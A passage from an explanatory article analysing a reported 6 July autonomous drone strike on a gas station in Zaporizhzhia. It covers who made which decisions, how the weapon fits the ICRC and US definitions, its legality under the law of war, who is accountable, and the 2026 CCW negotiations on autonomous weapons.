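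The strikes in Chuhuiv and Zaporizhzhia are the only ones known to have killed civilians where there is also a specific reason to think the drone was autonomous, and the evidence is considerably stronger for Zaporizhzhia. Bondar's claim is therefore reasonable as she worded it. She is unlikely to have meant that Russia had never used a fully autonomous drone in combat before, because she had argued in April that it probably had.

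Her claim is less well supported if any of its qualifications is dropped. The strike may not have been the first time an autonomous drone killed a person, given Kokhanovskyy's account, or even the first time a Russian one killed civilians, given Chuhuiv.

An earlier case could also come to light in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators can recognise a death caused by an autonomous drone only if enough of the drone survives and someone reads its memory. Until late August, public accounts of the 6 July attack described an ordinary drone strike, and the records of the attacks in May and June may include similar cases. On 24 June, when the tests were reportedly under way, Russian forces hit a gas station and killed someone in or around the city. It is not publicly known whether a pilot was flying the drone that killed that person.

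## What people decided, what the machine decided, and who is responsible

If the Ukrainian account of 6 July is right, people made most of the decisions that led to the three deaths, and software made only the last few.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| To attack gas stations in Zaporizhzhia | Russian commanders or planners |
| To send this drone to this station | The crew or its superiors |
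| To treat propane tanks as targets | The developers, or whoever loaded the target list |
| To use a drone that nobody could call back | Commanders |
| To launch that day | The crew or its superiors |
| Which object at the station to hit | Software |
| When to turn and dive | Software |
| Whether to stop because people were nearby | Nobody, unless the software had a rule for it |

The software's role is also the least certain, because the drone may have hit the wall before the software picked out anything at the station.

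Two Ukrainians whom Kramer quoted described the drone differently, though they may well agree about what happened. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the city's air defence commander, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Vadym Kushnikov, the Kharkiv drone expert, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". Minaiev's description fits the choice of the tank, which no person made or approved during the flight, but not the choice of the station. Kushnikov's fits the route and the target list, which people had set beforehand. But "preprogrammed" can also suggest that someone knew exactly what the drone would hit, and nobody did if software picked the tank out of the camera image.

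Kramer adds that an AI system derives its own rules from data, so no one can fully predict what it will do. Even if the crew knew that the detector had found tanks in most of its test pictures, they could not be sure it would pick out a tank rather than a white van at a station where it had never been tested.

The decisions behind a landmine are divided in a similar way. A soldier chooses the field and buries the mine, and weeks later someone steps on it and sets it off. Few people would say the mine decided to kill, and few would excuse the soldier because he did not choose the victim.

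### How retellings blurred the division

"Target" can mean either the gas station or the tank, which probably explains much of the confusion. Kramer wrote near the top of his article that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular station. Meduza kept that distinction, but the OECD incident entry did not. The phrase "independent targeting decisions" in the explanation under the entry is defensible if it refers to the tank, but the AI-generated summary states that the drone independently selected the gas station.

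Semafor did not mention that people chose the station, and wrote that the incident left machines "to interpret the laws of war". Kramer had attributed a similar statement to rights groups, who were talking about autonomous weapons in general. Nobody has reported that this drone's software dealt with law, so the worry is that no one was making a legal judgement in the last seconds of the flight.

The Polish technology site Spider's Web went further in an article headlined "The machine chose its target itself and killed" (*Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła*, 2026). The article's web address translates as "AI consciously killed a human", but Kramer's sources did not suggest that the software was conscious.

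These differences affect who seems responsible. A reader who thinks the drone found the gas station by itself may conclude that no Russian chose to attack it.

### Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once a person has activated such a weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The strike is triggered when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use AI, and the ICRC counts mines as a simple example. The definition excludes a weapon that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already specified.

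The US Defense Department's definition is similar, covering a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The department adopted this wording in 2012 and kept it almost unchanged in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

Both definitions include weapons that a person can supervise and override. A drone with an antenna could therefore still be autonomous. What counts is how the drone finds its target, so the answer depends on which version of the flight is true:

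| Version of the flight | ICRC definition | US definition |
|---|---|---|
| The software looked for any propane tank near the station | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| The software looked for one tank that a person had picked from a picture | Probably not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The software navigated to a map position and the drone dived there | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The software could select tanks, but the drone hit the wall first | An autonomous weapon, but it did not select what it hit | Probably the same |

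The "probably" in the first row comes from the US category of semi-autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, an online law and policy forum, these weapons can attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon describes such a group as a discrete group of potential targets, but it is unclear how broadly the Pentagon reads that phrase. A Russian lawyer could argue that the tanks at one gas station are a discrete group and that the crew selected them by choosing the station.

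The argument is weak if the crew gave the drone only a place and a category. The software might then have steered toward a similar tank in a neighbouring yard, outside the group the crew had supposedly selected. The argument would be stronger if the software ignored everything outside the station's boundary, but no one has said publicly whether it did.

If Ukrainian officials' account is correct, the weapon meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and probably the American one too. Meeting either definition does not make a weapon illegal. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even US policy does not generally require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does.

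### Whether the gas station was a lawful target

Under the law of war, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. According to the ICRC, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. If an attacker is unsure whether an object that normally has a civilian purpose is a military objective, the treaty rule is to presume that it is civilian.

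A gas station can become a military objective through use, for example if an army unit depends on it for fuel, whereas a warship is one by nature. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way.

Russia's best argument would start from Ukrainian troops' heavy reliance on commercial gas stations, which the defence expert Viktor Kevliuk described when discussing the wider campaign. But that applies to gas stations in general, and the ICRC rejects such sweeping classifications. The planners would have needed information about this station that was recent enough to be accurate that afternoon. The same-day reports mention damaged cars and injured civilians but no military vehicles. This isn't conclusive, since Ukrainian officials might not have announced that soldiers were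 there.

If the station was civilian, aiming any weapon at it was unlawful. The pumps, tanks and canopy were civilian too, so it would not matter which the software selected. A pilot or mortar crew attacking the same station would have broken the same rule.

Even if the station was a military objective, the attackers could not lawfully strike it if they expected civilian harm that was excessive compared with the military advantage, including harm from foreseeable effects of the explosion, such as a gas fire. They also had to take all feasible precautions. These include checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, warning civilians when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. A daytime attack on a station beside an apartment building would be hard to defend under these rules unless the military advantage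 was large.

A crew using an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements early. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, although others disagree. The user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. If someone activated this drone at launch, perhaps 15 to 45 minutes before the explosion, the crew would have had to allow for anyone who might stop for fuel in the meantime.

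The attack is harder to justify because it was apparently a test. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to firing blind, and considers such an attack indiscriminate even if the weapon could be used lawfully elsewhere. States that have joined the relevant treaty must also review whether new weapons are legal, and repeat the review after changes that affect how they work. Lawyers reviewing the AI Molniya would have needed to know how often it mistook other objects for tanks and whether it could avoid buildings. If its developers were still trying to find that out over a city of 700,000 people, the commanders could hardly have known what the drone would do.

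### Who could answer for the deaths

The ICRC holds that people always decide to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, and remain accountable for it. On 6 July, those people were whoever chose the station, whoever ordered the flight, and the crew that launched the drone. A crash into a wall would not automatically excuse them, because anyone sending a low-flying drone among apartment blocks could foresee that it might hit one.

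The developers' responsibility is harder to judge. Someone trained the detector on propane tanks, and someone connected it to the steering, but they may not have known where crews would send the drone. Russia as a state would be responsible for what its forces did even if nobody identified the people involved.

Convicting an individual would require evidence of what that person knew and intended. The drone's autonomy would make some of that evidence harder to find, because there would be no pilot's video or conversation between pilot and commander during the dive. A defendant could also say that the software had gone wrong.

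Autonomy may also help a prosecutor show intent. A pilot who hits a gas tank can claim to have been aiming at an army truck next to it. But if the terrain images and target code that investigators describe came from the fatal drone, and the images lead to this station, they are close to a written record of what people wanted it to hit. A defendant could still argue that the station was a lawful target, but would find it harder to argue that the software chose a propane tank by mistake.

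Meduza's account of the Times report mentions neither a criminal case nor a Russian comment on the strike. A case would be normal, since Ukrainian prosecutors opened one over the two deaths in Chuhuiv in April. Gizmodo reported that Russia had not acknowledged the strike. Russia generally denies targeting civilians.

### Nobody could call the drone back

If the drone had no radio link or cable, nobody on the Russian side could have seen Tetiana Bubynets fleeing or turned the drone away.

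The duty to call off an attack is hard to fulfil with such a weapon. The ICRC argues that autonomy is no excuse for skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon, and that an attacker may have to choose a weapon that allows a person to intervene, if one is available. Russia had one, because piloted drones were reaching Zaporizhzhia in the same weeks. Russian commanders could reply that jamming made a pilot's link unreliable, and the law takes military circumstances into account when judging what is feasible. But an unreliable link can still work, and the attack on a gas station does not seem to have been urgent.

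The ICRC also wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time. If that is impossible, the weapon should destroy or neutralise itself once it no longer serves its military purpose. The self-destruct circuit reported on one AI Molniya would not meet this requirement, because it protects the technology rather than people on the ground.

A pilot might well not have saved anyone. If a pilot could make out people from 200 metres away, the Molniya's top speed of 22 metres a second would leave about nine seconds (200 ÷ 22) to notice them, decide and turn. The pilot might already have lost the video feed behind the buildings, or might not have cared, since piloted drones were killing civilians in the city too.

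Last-mile guidance can also leave a pilot unable to stop the drone in the final seconds. But the pilot has looked at the place shortly before, and could have chosen another target, or none, if people were there. On 6 July the crew had no chance to do this after launch.

### The case for restricting such weapons

Kramer wrote that the ICRC and rights groups vehemently oppose AI weapons without humans in the loop. The ICRC's own proposal, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is narrower. It would ban only autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the kinds of target and where, for how long and on what scale armies could use them.

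The ICRC's strongest argument is that whether an object is a lawful target often depends on facts a camera cannot show. An autonomous weapon searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could just as easily attack the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants to limit these weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status rarely changes. Armies have used most autonomous weapons in roughly this way so far, usually with no civilians present and a person supervising.

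The ban on targeting people would probably not have covered the drone of 6 July. From what Ukrainian officials have said, it was looking for gas equipment, and the three victims happened to be near where it exploded. The rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would have covered it, as would a rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present, which the ICRC also recommends.

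The ICRC's proposed limit would be easier to enforce than current law, which already forbids attacks on civilian gas stations. A prosecutor may now have to show that no army unit depended on the station. Under the proposal, it would be enough to show that an autonomous weapon was searching for propane tanks, because a propane tank is not a military objective by nature. A state willing to break the existing rule might still ignore the new one.

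### The case for weapons that can see

Some experts argue the opposite, that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons. As Kramer presents their argument, a weapon that can make decisions before striking, even if it sometimes gets them wrong, is safer than a bomb or shell that can't detect what it will hit.

There is a good case for this. An artillery crew cannot redirect an ordinary shell after firing it, even if a bus pulls in beside the target. A drone with a camera could turn away if it detected people, or crash in an empty field if it could not find its target. A more accurate weapon can also carry a smaller explosive charge. The Molniya usually carries a far smaller one than the glide bombs that Russia also drops on Zaporizhzhia.

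The ICRC replies that wars fought with sophisticated technology have still brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This fairly answers broad promises about humane weapons, but it does not show that a shell fired at the same target would do less harm than a drone.

The strike of 6 July does not refute the argument either, since a larger unguided weapon might have killed more people, but it exposes two weaknesses. A camera protects civilians only if the developers use it for that purpose, and Ukrainian officials say that here they used it to find civilian equipment. Better aim also does not make a weapon more humane when the target is a propane tank.

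For this city, it may also be better to compare the AI Molniya with its closest alternative, an ordinary Molniya, than with a blind shell. Both carry cameras, but a pilot watches the picture from the ordinary one. Replacing the pilot with a detector removed the only person who could have recognised something the developers had not trained the software to find. The argument for autonomy is better where jamming is so strong that the realistic alternative is a weapon flying to preset coordinates.

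If each drone no longer needs a pilot, an army can launch more of them, so a weapon that kills somewhat fewer civilians per strike could still kill more overall. No public data from Zaporizhzhia allow anyone to test this.

### The Geneva decision

Countries have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent its last three years working on draft elements for a possible agreement. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair later told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

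By then the drafters had removed the earlier versions' limit on targets to military objectives by nature. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored and proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other provisions were removed during the final session. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability would have been relevant to a case like this one, where investigators need to reconstruct what the software did. The report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

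On 25 August, the day after the Times report, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules. They said "the risks have intensified", ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the two leaders had made the same appeal before and the experts were about to finish their work.

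The decision came at a conference of the convention's 128 member states. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported beforehand that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. The talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November and ended with a pledge to develop rules within two years. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left the question open.

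The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said states would start drafting an international instrument. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing" (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). A diplomat quoted by Geo News was more hopeful, because a binding protocol remains possible and the deadline is short.

Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, and Russia has shown little sign that it would join. The protocol could still affect Russia indirectly by giving other governments a clear standard to cite and manufacturers a reason to watch who buys their components.

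Geo News reported alarm over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but did not mention the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Human Rights Watch's September article also referred only to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Delegates may have raised the strike during the week of talks without it appearing in news reports about the outcome, which leave out most of the debate.
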